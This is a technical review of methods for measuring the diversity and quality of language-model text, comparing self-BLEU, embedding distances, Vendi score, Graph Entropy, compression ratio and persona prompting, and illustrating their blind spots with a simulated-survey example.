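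Suppose that a program writes 1,000 sentences of ten words each, picking every word at random from a vocabulary of 5,000. There are 25 million possible word pairs, and the other 999 sentences contain about 9,000 of them, so the chance that any of the nine pairs in a given sentence has a match is about 0.3%. Matching runs of four words are many millions of times rarer, so self-BLEU-4 is 0 for practically every such set.

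The usual reply to this objection is to report quality and diversity together, but there are several ways to do that, and they can lead to different conclusions.

### A curve instead of a point

Two scores per model often don't settle which model is better. LeakGAN had better BLEU than the plain model but worse self-BLEU, and the two scores don't determine how much variety a given gain in quality is worth. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, solved this by varying the temperature, the number by which a program divides a model's raw scores for the next token before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

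Their samples from a model trained on news show the effect. At a temperature of 2, one sample begins "Front wants zero house blood number places". At 0.7, the sentences are fluent and differ from each other. At 0, the model writes the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

Lowering the plain model's temperature was enough to beat the GANs on a popular test of quality. In that test, a randomly initialised network stands in for real language, so researchers know exactly how probable each generated sequence is. The score is the average negative log-probability, and lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and LeakGAN 7.04, while the plain model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. Lowering the temperature involves no further training. It only makes the model produce its safest sequences more often, which this test doesn't penalise.

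Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. If one model has higher quality than another at every level of diversity, it is the better model. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user needs. The plain language models performed better than the GANs over the whole range, even though the search for good settings used 300 trials for the GANs and only 50 for the plain models.

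The same problem arises whenever two models play the same personas at a temperature of 1. One model may have a more spread-out distribution at that setting, in which case its lower self-BLEU would reflect a different position on the trade-off rather than a better simulation.

However, a curve can mislead if either of the scores it plots is a poor measure. Semeniuta and colleagues compared a language model with a GAN whose output included "a young woman is sitting on a into into". Their BLEU-4 scores were almost the same (0.204 and 0.197), but human raters gave the language model 3.37 out of 5 and the GAN 1.4. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found that a newer GAN did slightly better than a language model on a curve based on embeddings, but a curve based on perplexity and reverse perplexity suggested that the language model's samples were more diverse.

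### Comparing with real text directly

Semeniuta and colleagues also tested whether self-BLEU detects a loss of content. They sampled real sentences from fewer and fewer topics to imitate a generator that has collapsed onto a few subjects. Self-BLEU did not detect the change, because the sentences were still worded differently and didn't overlap much more than before. It could also fail to detect that nobody in a simulated population ever mentions cost.

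Reverse perplexity did rise as topics disappeared, and so did the Fréchet distance, which compares the embeddings of real and generated texts. It is

FD = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2))

where μᵣ and μ_g are the average embeddings of the real and generated texts, Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If an embedding were a single number, this would reduce to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The distance therefore increases if the generated texts are about the wrong things on average, if they vary too little, or if they vary too much. Self-BLEU treats that last case as an improvement.

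The Fréchet distance reacted less than BLEU when Semeniuta and colleagues swapped words within sentences, possibly because the embedding model they used largely ignored word positions. They recommend reporting several measures, which can disagree. In their results, one version of SeqGAN had slightly higher human ratings than the language model (3.49 against 3.37) but a worse reverse perplexity (94.6 against 80.3), which suggests better sentences but poorer coverage. Overall, they found no GAN convincingly better than the language model.

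Montahaei and colleagues proposed MS-Jaccard, a joint measure that still uses n-grams. It counts how often each n-gram occurs per sentence in the real and the generated text. For each n-gram length, it adds up the smaller of the two counts for every n-gram and divides that total by the sum of the larger counts. The final score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

Suppose two real residents say "build the road" and "stop the road", and two agents both say "build the road". The agents' replies score a perfect 1 on BLEU-2 with the residents' replies as references. MS-Jaccard-2 compares each n-gram's average count per reply in the two groups, then divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. This gives 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, for single words and 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, for word pairs. The MS-Jaccard-2 score is the geometric mean of the two ratios, 0.65, and it is below 1 only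 because no agent opposes the road. Random words would score close to 0, since they share few n-grams with the residents' replies.

In practice, text samples don't reach the maximum MS-Jaccard-4 score of 1. Real training captions scored only 0.430 against the test captions, because two samples of human writing never contain exactly the same phrases. MaliGAN scored 0.345 and the plain model 0.322, but the plain model scored higher on news and film reviews. The rankings mostly agreed with those from full temperature curves, which take much more work to produce.

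A researcher can't tell from a single joint score what is wrong with a population. In an example from Le Bronnec and colleagues, a reference set of news articles covers world news and sport. One test set contains only world news, while another adds business and science to both topics. MAUVE, a joint score based on embeddings, was almost the same for both test sets. In a simulated survey, a researcher relying on such a score would confuse a population that lacks a common opinion with one that contains two invented ones.

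Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Precision is the share of generated texts that are close to some human text, and recall is the share of human texts that are close to some generated text. A text is close to another if it is no farther from it than that other text's fourth-nearest neighbor in its own set. Random words should have low precision, and one good sentence repeated should have high precision but low recall. The values stabilized only at about 3,000 texts per set, more than most surveys of simulated people provide.

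*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent pair of scores, one for fidelity and one for diversity. Fidelity depends on the average distance from each generated text, or cluster of texts, to the nearest real one. Diversity depends on the extra distance when the generated texts must also cover all the real ones in the right proportions. Each distance is divided by the average distance between two randomly drawn real texts, then converted by an exponential function into a score with a maximum of 1.

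Suppose half the residents support the road and half oppose it, with a distance of 1 between the two opinions. The average distance between two random residents is then 0.5. If every agent supports the road, fidelity is 1, because each agent shares the opinion of some resident. To match the residents' even split, half the agents would have to move a distance of 1, an average of 0.5 per agent, so diversity is exp(−0.5/0.5), or 0.37.

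Suppose the agents write gibberish at a distance of 3 from both opinions. Fidelity falls to exp(−3/0.5), or 0.002. But because both opinions are equally far away, covering both requires no more distance than reaching the nearest one, so diversity is a perfect 1. The random-words objection therefore applies to this diversity score too if a researcher reports it without the fidelity score. The two scores were informative together in an experiment with synthetic mathematics problems. Sets that Wang and colleagues had built to be more varied scored higher on diversity at similar fidelity, and models trained on them solved more test problems.

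### Nucleus sampling and the human value

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced *nucleus sampling*, a way of choosing the next token, and judged generated text by how close its perplexity and self-BLEU were to those of human text. At each step, nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95, and picks one of them at random. The set may contain a single token after "the United States of" and hundreds at the start of a story, whereas the older top-k method always keeps the same number.

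The study used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. It calculated self-BLEU by scoring 1,000 of these passages, each against the other 4,999, and averaging the scores. It also used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of both the generated passages and human ones.

| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU-4 | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
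| Always the likeliest token | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top 640 tokens | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| All tokens | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Text with the lowest self-BLEU or perplexity is not necessarily the best. Sampling from all tokens gives a lower self-BLEU than nucleus sampling or human writing, but its perplexity is almost twice the human value, and a sample about stranded whales includes an invented animal called the "umidauda". Perplexity is far lower than for human writing when the model always takes the most likely token, but about three in four of the resulting passages end in a loop.

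Human text lies between these extremes because people don't usually choose the most predictable word, but they still use some of the same phrases. The study suggests that their word choice is less predictable because they avoid stating the obvious. But people writing about a new road will tend to use the phrase "the new road", and residents who share a concern will often word it alike. A self-BLEU well below the human value means that the agents' texts lack these ordinary overlaps, which can be a sign of incoherence or forced originality.

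To calculate HUSE, a classifier tries to tell human passages from generated ones using the model's probability for each passage and people's ratings of how typical it seems. The score is higher when the classifier fails more often. Nucleus sampling scored highest, with the top-640 method close behind. Both methods give most tokens a probability of zero, which would have pushed their HUSE almost to 0, so the study mixed in 10% of the model's full distribution.

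Self-BLEU also doesn't measure repetition within a passage. Of the passages generated by always choosing the likeliest token, 74% end in a loop, yet the full set scores only 0.50. A phrase that one passage repeats twenty times doesn't raise the score if no other passage contains it.

A poor simulation can also match the human value, because self-BLEU is an average. If half the agents write near-copies that score 0.62 and the other half write gibberish that scores 0, the population scores 0.31, the same as the human passages.

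Human writing also has no single self-BLEU score that generated text should match. With thousands of possible references, web pages scored 0.31, and Montahaei and colleagues found scores from 0.26 for news to 0.49 for captions. In 2026 researchers still use self-BLEU to measure wording, often beside an embedding measure of meaning, as in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) and *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026). But some judge it by fixed limits. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) treats scores under 12 on a scale of 100 as high diversity and scores of 20 or more as a risk of "template-like repetition". All four samples of human writing would fall into that worst band, since the lowest score among them is 26 on the same scale.

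## Two tests of the measures on text whose variety is known

Researchers can compare agents' scores with those of human texts, but this doesn't show whether a measure tracks variety. To test that, they score sets of texts that they can already rank from least to most varied, and check whether the scores give the same ranking. They usually summarize the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

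Tevet and Berant tested n-gram measures, embedding measures and human raters in this way, on sets of five or ten replies. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items, in a benchmark called EmbDivBench.

### Raising the temperature and rewording a reply

For their temperature test, Tevet and Berant had language models finish short stories, answer Reddit comments and continue three-word openings from film dialogue. The models wrote ten texts per context at each of 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. These sets of ten should become more varied as the temperature rises.

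For the content test, crowd workers wrote five answers to the same kinds of context, making them as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one answer and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning but changing the words. This produced 100 varied and 100 uniform sets per task, including the two sets of replies about the first 20 minutes of a film.

The tests used two n-gram measures, distinct-n and n-gram cosine. Distinct-n is the share of a set's n-grams that are distinct. N-gram cosine counts the n-grams in each reply and averages the cosine distance over all pairs of replies. It is TF-IDF diversity without the idf weights, and it counts runs of up to five words as well as single words. Sentence-BERT, the strongest of three neural measures on content, averages the distances between embeddings in the same way. Crowd workers also rated the variety of each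 set from 1 to 5.

| Rank correlation (stories / Reddit replies / film openings) | Temperature | Content | Content, with wording matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.04 / −0.01 / 0.12 |
| N-gram cosine | 0.71 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.28 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.60 / 0.75 |
| Human raters | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.70 / 0.84 |

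On the temperature test, counting n-grams beat human judgement. Tevet and Berant think this is because temperature mostly changes the wording, and their samples are consistent with that. In one story, John sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, most of the endings are "It was a fire." At 1.1 they include "It turned out to be a mechanic", which has new words but makes little sense. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because people did about as well as the n-gram measures when they compared two sets directly instead of rating one at a time.

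Raising the temperature to make a simulated population more varied will almost certainly improve its n-gram scores, but the agents may still hold the same opinions as before.

The order of the measures reverses on the content test. The test has only two levels of variety, so even a measure that separates them perfectly reaches a correlation of only 0.87 if it gives every set a different score. The human raters' 0.85 on stories is therefore close to perfect. With the best possible cut-off, their ratings sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with 90% for Sentence-BERT, 77% for either n-gram measure and 50% for guessing. On Reddit replies, the figures for people, Sentence-BERT and the n-gram measures were lower and closer together, at 81%, 79% and about 67%.

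The n-gram measures did better than chance because people almost always need different words to say different things. To reduce this advantage, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and kept half of them, chosen so that the varied and uniform sets had similar distinct-n scores. Distinct-n was bound to fail on that selection, so its near-zero correlations are uninformative. The fall in n-gram cosine's correlation is more informative, although the two measures are closely related. Sentence-BERT and the human raters still distinguished most of the varied sets from the uniform ones.

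This is the closest thing to a direct test of TF-IDF diversity, because idf weights don't help with paraphrases. But the test uses extremes. Simulated populations usually fall between five versions of one answer and five answers from someone trying to be different, and the results don't show how well any measure handles that range.

Human ratings have problems too. In pilot sessions, people gave low variety ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge the quality of one reply first and then told them to ignore quality. Raters also had trouble judging wording separately from content. On Reddit replies, ratings of wording had a correlation of 0.56 with content variety, almost as high as the 0.67 for ratings of content. Rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair in it and averaging (0.81 against 0.74 on the temperature test), and cost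 a third as much.

### Self-BLEU on paraphrases and shuffled sentences

Tevet and Berant describe self-BLEU but did not test it. They also left out perplexity, by which they mean a model's perplexity on human text, because their tests don't supply a sample of such text. The replies could still have been scored by their perplexity under an outside model, but how well that measure would have done is unknown.

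Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested self-BLEU in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. They had models write sets of four sentences, with every sentence in a set using the same few words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". They made less varied sets by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others, and incoherent sets by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words.

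| Average score for sets from GPT-4-turbo | Self-BLEU-4 (lower = more varied) | Mean embedding distance (higher = more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary sentences | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it, one other | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Four nonsensical sentences | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Four ordinary sentences with their words shuffled | 0.01 | 0.28 |

On average, self-BLEU ranks the paraphrased sets correctly, because a model's paraphrases usually keep some phrases, but the scores of individual sets overlap a great deal. In one example, four descriptions of a couple walking a dog that mean almost the same thing have a better self-BLEU-3 than four that describe different situations, including one where the dog stays at home. Shuffling gives self-BLEU-4 a nearly perfect score and barely changes the embedding distance. But embedding distance does not detect grammatical nonsense, which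 has the highest distance in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the sets and counted how often each measure matched GPT-4o's judgment of which of two sets was more varied. For fluent sets, self-BLEU-4 matched in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the sentences, and the best embedding measure matched in 72% to 80%. For incoherent sets, self-BLEU-4 matched in only 30% to 43%, which is worse than guessing.

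That last result needs some caution because GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as variety, so its ratings were bound to disagree with any measure that rewards nonsense. People checked the ratings only on fluent sets, where they agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time. The advantage of embeddings also depended on the task. When models had to explain why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, self-BLEU-4 and the best embedding measure each agreed with GPT-4o in about 77% of cases.

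### Two crowds with the same average distance

Embeddings change how a program represents the texts, but the usual score is still an average over all pairs. A small example shows what the average leaves out. Two crowds of four residents say what the new road will bring:

| Replies | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "faster cars" twice, "louder buses" twice | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.77 |
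| "faster cars", "louder cars", "faster buses", "louder buses" | 0.67 | 2.83 | 4.16 |

The first crowd has two different replies and the second has four, but TF-IDF diversity is 0.67 for both. In the first crowd, four of the six pairs have no word in common (distance 1) and the other two are copies (distance 0). In the second, two pairs have no word in common (distance 1) and four share one of their two words (distance 0.5). The distances in each crowd add up to 4, so their mean is 4/6, or 0.67. The choice of idf formula makes no difference because every word occurs in two of the four replies.

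Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that does separate such crowds. A program builds a table of the similarities between all n texts, with 1 for each text against itself, and divides every entry by n. It then calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. If the texts are vectors of length 1, each eigenvalue is the share of their total squared length that lies along one of several perpendicular directions. The score is

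Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

The Vendi score is an effective number of completely different texts. It is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if no two have anything in common. The first crowd has two eigenvalues of 1/2, which gives a score of 2. The second has eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 2.83. That is less than 4 because the replies share words. Ten equal groups with nothing in common score 10 and fifty score 50, so the score doesn't level off the way the average distance does.

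Average distance and Vendi score also disagree on real data. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using the first 2,500 valid molecules from each. One program was among the most diverse by average distance and the least diverse by Vendi score. Its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the clusters differed enough from each other to keep the average distance high. A simulated population of many small groups of clones would likewise score high on average distance and low on Vendi score.

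Like self-BLEU, the Vendi score counts random noise as diversity, and it depends entirely on the similarities used to compute it. When those similarities are based on word counts, group A from the earlier example, whose members all support the road in different words, has a Vendi score of 4. Group B, whose members disagree but follow one template, has a score of 1.5.

Graph Entropy, the other measure in the table, starts from the distances. For each text, a program adds up its distances to all the others and calculates what share of that total each of them contributes. The entropy of the shares measures how evenly the total is spread:

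Hᵢ = −Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between texts i and j, and Graph Entropy is the sum of Hᵢ over all the texts. In the first crowd, each reply is at distances of 0, 1 and 1 from the others. Two of the others each contribute half of its total distance, so the entropy per reply is ln 2, or 0.69, and the Graph Entropy of the four replies is 2.77. In the second crowd, the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the shares of the total are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the entropy per reply is 1.04. Near-copies lower the score because they add almost nothing to each other's total distance.

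Because of this division, shrinking every distance in a set by the same factor changes neither the shares nor Graph Entropy. Every pair of replies is at a distance of 1 in group A and, with plain word counts, 0.125 in group B. Graph Entropy is at its maximum for both groups, so a researcher who used it alone would consider four fillings of one template as diverse as four replies with no words in common.

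Mathematicians have set formal requirements to rule out such faults. Monotonicity requires a diversity score to rise if some of the distances rise and none fall. Uniqueness is meant to stop a set with duplicates from outscoring a more diverse set without them. *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs* (Velikonivtsev, Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proves that the average distance meets the first requirement but not the second. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that the average can even reach its maximum on a set with duplicates. For example, on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, four agents with two identical ones at each end have an average distance of 0.67, while four spaced evenly from end to end have an average of only 0.56.

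Graph Entropy fails monotonicity. If all the distances are equal and one of them grows, the shares become less even and the score falls.

### EmbDivBench

Su and colleagues built their benchmark by changing variety, balance and disparity one at a time. Each set has 10,000 items, and each component has five levels. For variety, the number of topics rises from 10 to 50. For balance, the split among the 50 topics ranges from equal shares to one where a single topic makes up half of the items and four others together make up 30%. For disparity, the 50 topics come from 10 broad domains at the lowest level and from 50 at the highest.

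Each test has two versions. In one, the items are simulated vectors, random points scattered around the centre of each topic, so the true order is certain. In the other, they are sentences from Wikipedia, which MiniLM, a small embedding model, converts to vectors. Each test uses five random seeds. With five levels, a measure that swaps two neighbouring sets still gets a rank correlation of 0.9.

On the simulated vectors, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between seeds. Mean pairwise distance was one of them, though it wasn't perfect on variety or balance. On the Wikipedia sentences no measure did as well, and the average correlation of mean pairwise distance fell by about half. Graph Entropy did best, with an average of 0.88 over the three components. Three others came fairly close:

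- Cluster inertia, which adds up the squared distances between items and the centres of their clusters, averaged 0.85.
- Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, averaged 0.82.
- The Vendi score averaged 0.77.

No measure responded to only one component in either version. Su and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.9 with that component and at most 0.2, in either direction, with the other two. A rise in a single score therefore doesn't show which component changed. If the agents in a product test score higher after a change of prompt, they might be raising more complaints, spreading more evenly over the same complaints, or raising complaints that differ more from each other.

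The study advises, "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance." For variety, it recommends Chamfer distance or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the items. It recommends the same network length for disparity and Graph Entropy for balance. Chamfer distance shares a weakness with self-BLEU. If every reply in a population has one exact copy, every reply's nearest neighbour is at distance 0, so the Chamfer distance is also 0. In the sentence sets of Zhang and colleagues, sets of two sentences with one paraphrase each had a lower Chamfer distance (0.03) than sets of one sentence with two paraphrases and an unrelated fourth sentence (0.10), although the second kind of set contains more repetition.

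The ranking of the measures depends partly on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonably on both with the much larger Qwen3, and well on balance but poorly on variety with E5. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. Su and colleagues base their conclusions on MiniLM because it is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, while the two larger models are built for search. That choice is sensible, but the same measure may not rank first with a different embedding model.

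The true order in the Wikipedia version is also less certain than it sounds, because it uses topic labels to represent meaning. One of the researchers read 750 sentences and found that 134 (17.9%) gave no evidence of their topic. For example, a sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics is labelled "Prisons" because he invented a metal detector that prisons use. Closely related topics can also fall in different domains. The benchmark treats "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" as far apart for this reason.

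Label noise does less damage if it affects all five levels equally, and the study found no significant trend across levels. However, a check of 50 sentences per level could easily miss a moderate trend, and on the variety test the noise rate was 12% in the sets with 10 topics and 20% to 28% in the others. Stray sentences add content of their own, so having more of them at the higher levels would make the sets slightly easier to order.

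All the texts are single sentences of 100 to 300 characters, whereas many survey answers are shorter and an agent's collected posts are much longer. The benchmark also tests only whether the scores are in the right order, so a measure can do well even if its scores hardly change. For example, when 10,000 texts are split into ten equal groups of identical texts, with all the groups equally far apart, Graph Entropy gives an average of 9.10 per text. With fifty such groups, it gives 9.19. The Vendi score rises from 10 to 50, so it is better for reporting how much more varied one population is than another.

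### What carries over to TF-IDF diversity

Su and colleagues did not test TF-IDF diversity, so any conclusion about it from their results depends on the formula it shares with mean pairwise distance.

The algebraic results apply to both. Whatever the numbers in the vectors represent, two populations of equal size with the same average vector get the same score, as the residents' comments about cars and buses did. Both scores also level off as the number of groups grows, which may be one reason for the poor results on variety. Among equal-sized groups with nothing in common, going from 40 groups to 50 raises the average only from 0.975 to 0.980, and a chance difference in how related the topics are could easily outweigh that.

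The size of the loss for embeddings on real text can't be assumed to hold for TF-IDF. Su and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from noise in the sentences, from the way embedding models arrange text, or from both, and only the noise would affect word counts. With TF-IDF, however, two sentences on the same topic can be almost as far apart as two on different topics, because they often share few words apart from common ones. TF-IDF might well do worse than embeddings on short sentences, but nobody has tested this on EmbDivBench.

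The Vendi score can fix the averaging problem without giving up TF-IDF, because it can be computed from any table of cosine similarities, including one from TF-IDF vectors. It would then measure the effective number of different vocabularies, though not of different opinions.

### Comparing the averages of two sets

Some researchers compare two sets of texts by averaging the vectors in each set and calculating the cosine similarity of the two averages. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTIDEABENCH* that this similarity gives very little information about which texts the sets contain, which limits its use as a quick way to compare simulated agents with real people.

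Their benchmark has language models propose research ideas from a list of papers that either the researchers supply or the model finds. The two lists for the same subfield overlapped by only 3% on average, yet the cosine similarity of their averages was 0.868.

To find out what such a number means, Mo and colleagues took lists of papers on 100 topics and replaced a growing share of the papers with others on the same topic. The similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.953 when 40% of the papers were replaced, and to 0.884 when all were. Lists on different topics scored 0.206. The measure is therefore much more sensitive to a change of topic than to a change of papers within a topic.

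When agents and residents all write about the same road, the subject alone could produce a similarity near 0.9, even if the residents are divided and the agents are not. The two crowds that talk about cars and buses would score exactly 1, since their average word vectors are identical. A researcher can find the baseline by comparing two random halves of the human replies. Only a score clearly below that baseline is evidence of a difference, and a score at the baseline doesn't show that the populations match.

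Measures that keep the papers separate did distinguish the two kinds of list. The Vendi score was 4.08 for the supplied papers and 8.31 for those the models found, although longer lists can also raise this score. Another check measured how often a paper and its nearest neighbour came from different lists. That share should be about one half if the lists are well mixed. It was 0.519 for random halves of a single topic and 0.331 for the two real lists. The same check on a simulated population would show whether the agents' replies lie among the residents' replies or form their own clusters.

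## Persona prompts and video comments: how length affects the scores

The sentences in EmbDivBench were all between 100 and 300 characters long. Simulated people's answers vary more in length, because a different persona or a reworded prompt can change how much a model writes. Most diversity scores change with length, which affects how to interpret two studies that tested whether personas make generated text more varied.

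### Detailed and short personas

Developers often generate training data by having a model play thousands of people, assuming that detailed personas lead to varied text. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested that assumption in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly, a collection of prompts and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of descriptions written by language models. They made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause. For example, a PR manager with knowledge of press releases for influencers became "a PR manager".

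Four instruction-tuned models answered every prompt without a persona and as each of the 100 people, which makes 10,000 prompt-persona pairs for each kind of persona. To score the answers, Kambhatla and colleagues randomly assigned each prompt a different persona, measured the variety of the resulting 100 answers, and averaged the results over 100 such assignments.

Each of the 100 answers in a set responds to a different prompt, and much of the variety comes from the prompts. In a survey, everyone answers the same question, so personas could make more difference there than in this study.

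### Compression ratio and the effect of length

One of the study's five measures is the compression ratio, which *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends as a fast substitute for many n-gram scores. A program joins all the texts into one file and compresses it with gzip, a common compression tool. When gzip reaches a run of characters that occurred earlier, it stores a short reference to the earlier copy instead. The score is

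compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A file of 1,000 kilobytes that gzip shrinks to 400 has a compression ratio of 2.5, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Group B's members fill one template with different opinions of the road, so gzip could replace most of the second, third and fourth replies with references to the first. It could replace little in group A, whose four supporters share no words. Like self-BLEU, the compression ratio would make group A look more diverse because its wording varies, even though its members agree.

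Gzip detects repetition only within the last 32 kilobytes of text, or roughly 5,000 words. In a large population, the compression ratio can therefore depend on the order of the texts, so shuffling them first is safer.

A variant replaces every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, before compressing the text. This detects sentence patterns that recur with different words. For example, Llama-2's news summaries often begin with a person's role and name followed by "has", as in "England striker Andy Cole has warned".

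Longer texts usually look more repetitive because people and models reuse more of their words as they write more. The number of distinct words in a text grows roughly as a power of the total number of words, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.7, tripling the length of every answer would multiply the share of distinct words by 3^(−0.3), or 0.72, which is a 28% drop without any change in style.

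*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* measured how strongly each score was related to the total number of words in sets of news summaries.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with total words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repetition | How often a text's 4-grams occur in other texts | 0.90 |
| Compression ratio | Repeated strings in the joined texts | 0.87 |
| N-gram diversity | Share of n-grams that are distinct, added up for n = 1 to 4 | 0.81 |
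| Moving-average type-token ratio | Share of words that are distinct within a sliding window of fixed size | 0.79 |
| BERTScore | Similarity between the token embeddings of two texts | 0.58 |
| Self-BLEU | N-gram overlap between texts | 0.24 |

These correlations are rough because the study had only six models and three kinds of human text. They also combine the effect of length on the scores with actual differences in repetition. The sliding window was designed to be insensitive to length, but its correlation is still 0.79, which suggests that the models that wrote the most also repeated themselves more.

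The low figure for self-BLEU is weak evidence that length doesn't affect it. Nearly all the self-BLEU scores in this collection were close to zero, so there was hardly any overlap for length to change. Agents who all answer the same question will share many more phrases.

To remove the effect of length, the study cut all the texts about each news story to the length of the shortest one. The compression ratios for one of its two news collections show how much the comparison changed:

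| Source | Average words | Full texts | Cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 310 | 2.51 | 2.16 |
| Human summaries | 21 | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| StableLM | 109 | 2.75 | 2.34 |
| FlanT5 | 21 | 2.67 | 2.49 |

At full length, the articles appear more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries, but after cutting they are the most varied texts in the table. StableLM and FlanT5 also swap ranks. Even before cutting, length could not explain why FlanT5's summaries were much more repetitive than the human ones, because both were equally short.

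Many of the scores also correlate with each other. The compression ratio correlates moderately to highly with the other n-gram measures, and weakly only with self-BLEU and BERTScore. Length may explain part of this, because two scores that both vary with length will also correlate with each other. Reporting a compression ratio, an n-gram diversity score and a type-token ratio therefore provides much less than three independent pieces of evidence. The study recommends reporting compression ratio, its part-of-speech variant, self-repetition and self-BLEU, always with the length of the texts. It advises against BERTScore, which barely varied between sources.

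### What the word limit changed

Kambhatla and colleagues included BERTScore but not self-BLEU, so their results are not direct evidence about self-BLEU. But they did control for length in a second round, where they instructed the model in each prompt to stay within the length of the human answer, rounded up to the nearest ten words. The human answers had a compression ratio of 2.51.

| Compression ratio (lower = more varied) | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
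|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, word limit | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Llama 70B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama 70B, word limit | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Llama 8B | 2.77 | 2.64 | 2.63 |
| Llama 8B, word limit | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Llama 1B | 2.74 | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Llama 1B, word limit | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Adding detail to the personas made almost no difference. It lowered DeepSeek's ratio by 0.03 or 0.04 and changed the Llama models' ratios by at most 0.01. Using any persona lowered the ratio by 0.04 to 0.14. For the Llama models without a persona, the word limit lowered the ratio by 0.18 to 0.25, a larger effect than either adding a persona or making it more detailed.

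Without the length limit, the human answers looked clearly more varied than the Llama models' answers. With the limit, Llama 70B playing a persona had the same ratio as the human answers, and the two smaller models had slightly lower ratios, so most of the apparent human advantage on this measure came from a difference in length. The human answers still had more varied sentence patterns than the answers from all three Llama models, with a part-of-speech ratio of 4.91 against 5.04 or more.

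The word limit is only an instruction, so it doesn't make lengths equal the way cutting the texts does. It may also change what a model writes, since an answer written to fit 50 words differs from the first 50 words of a long one.

Personas did less well on other measures. They increased self-repetition in all three Llama models but reduced it in DeepSeek. For the 70B Llama model, detailed personas raised it from 1.89 to 2.50, and from 0.52 to 0.68 with the word limit. Stock openings may be one reason for the increase, since several of the printed answers start with a phrase like "As a PR manager". BERTScore hardly changed for any model.

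Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that variety improves with model size, but their numbers don't support this well. The Llama models have nearly the same compression ratios, though they range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Only DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion, stands out, and it differs from the others in its training as well as its size.

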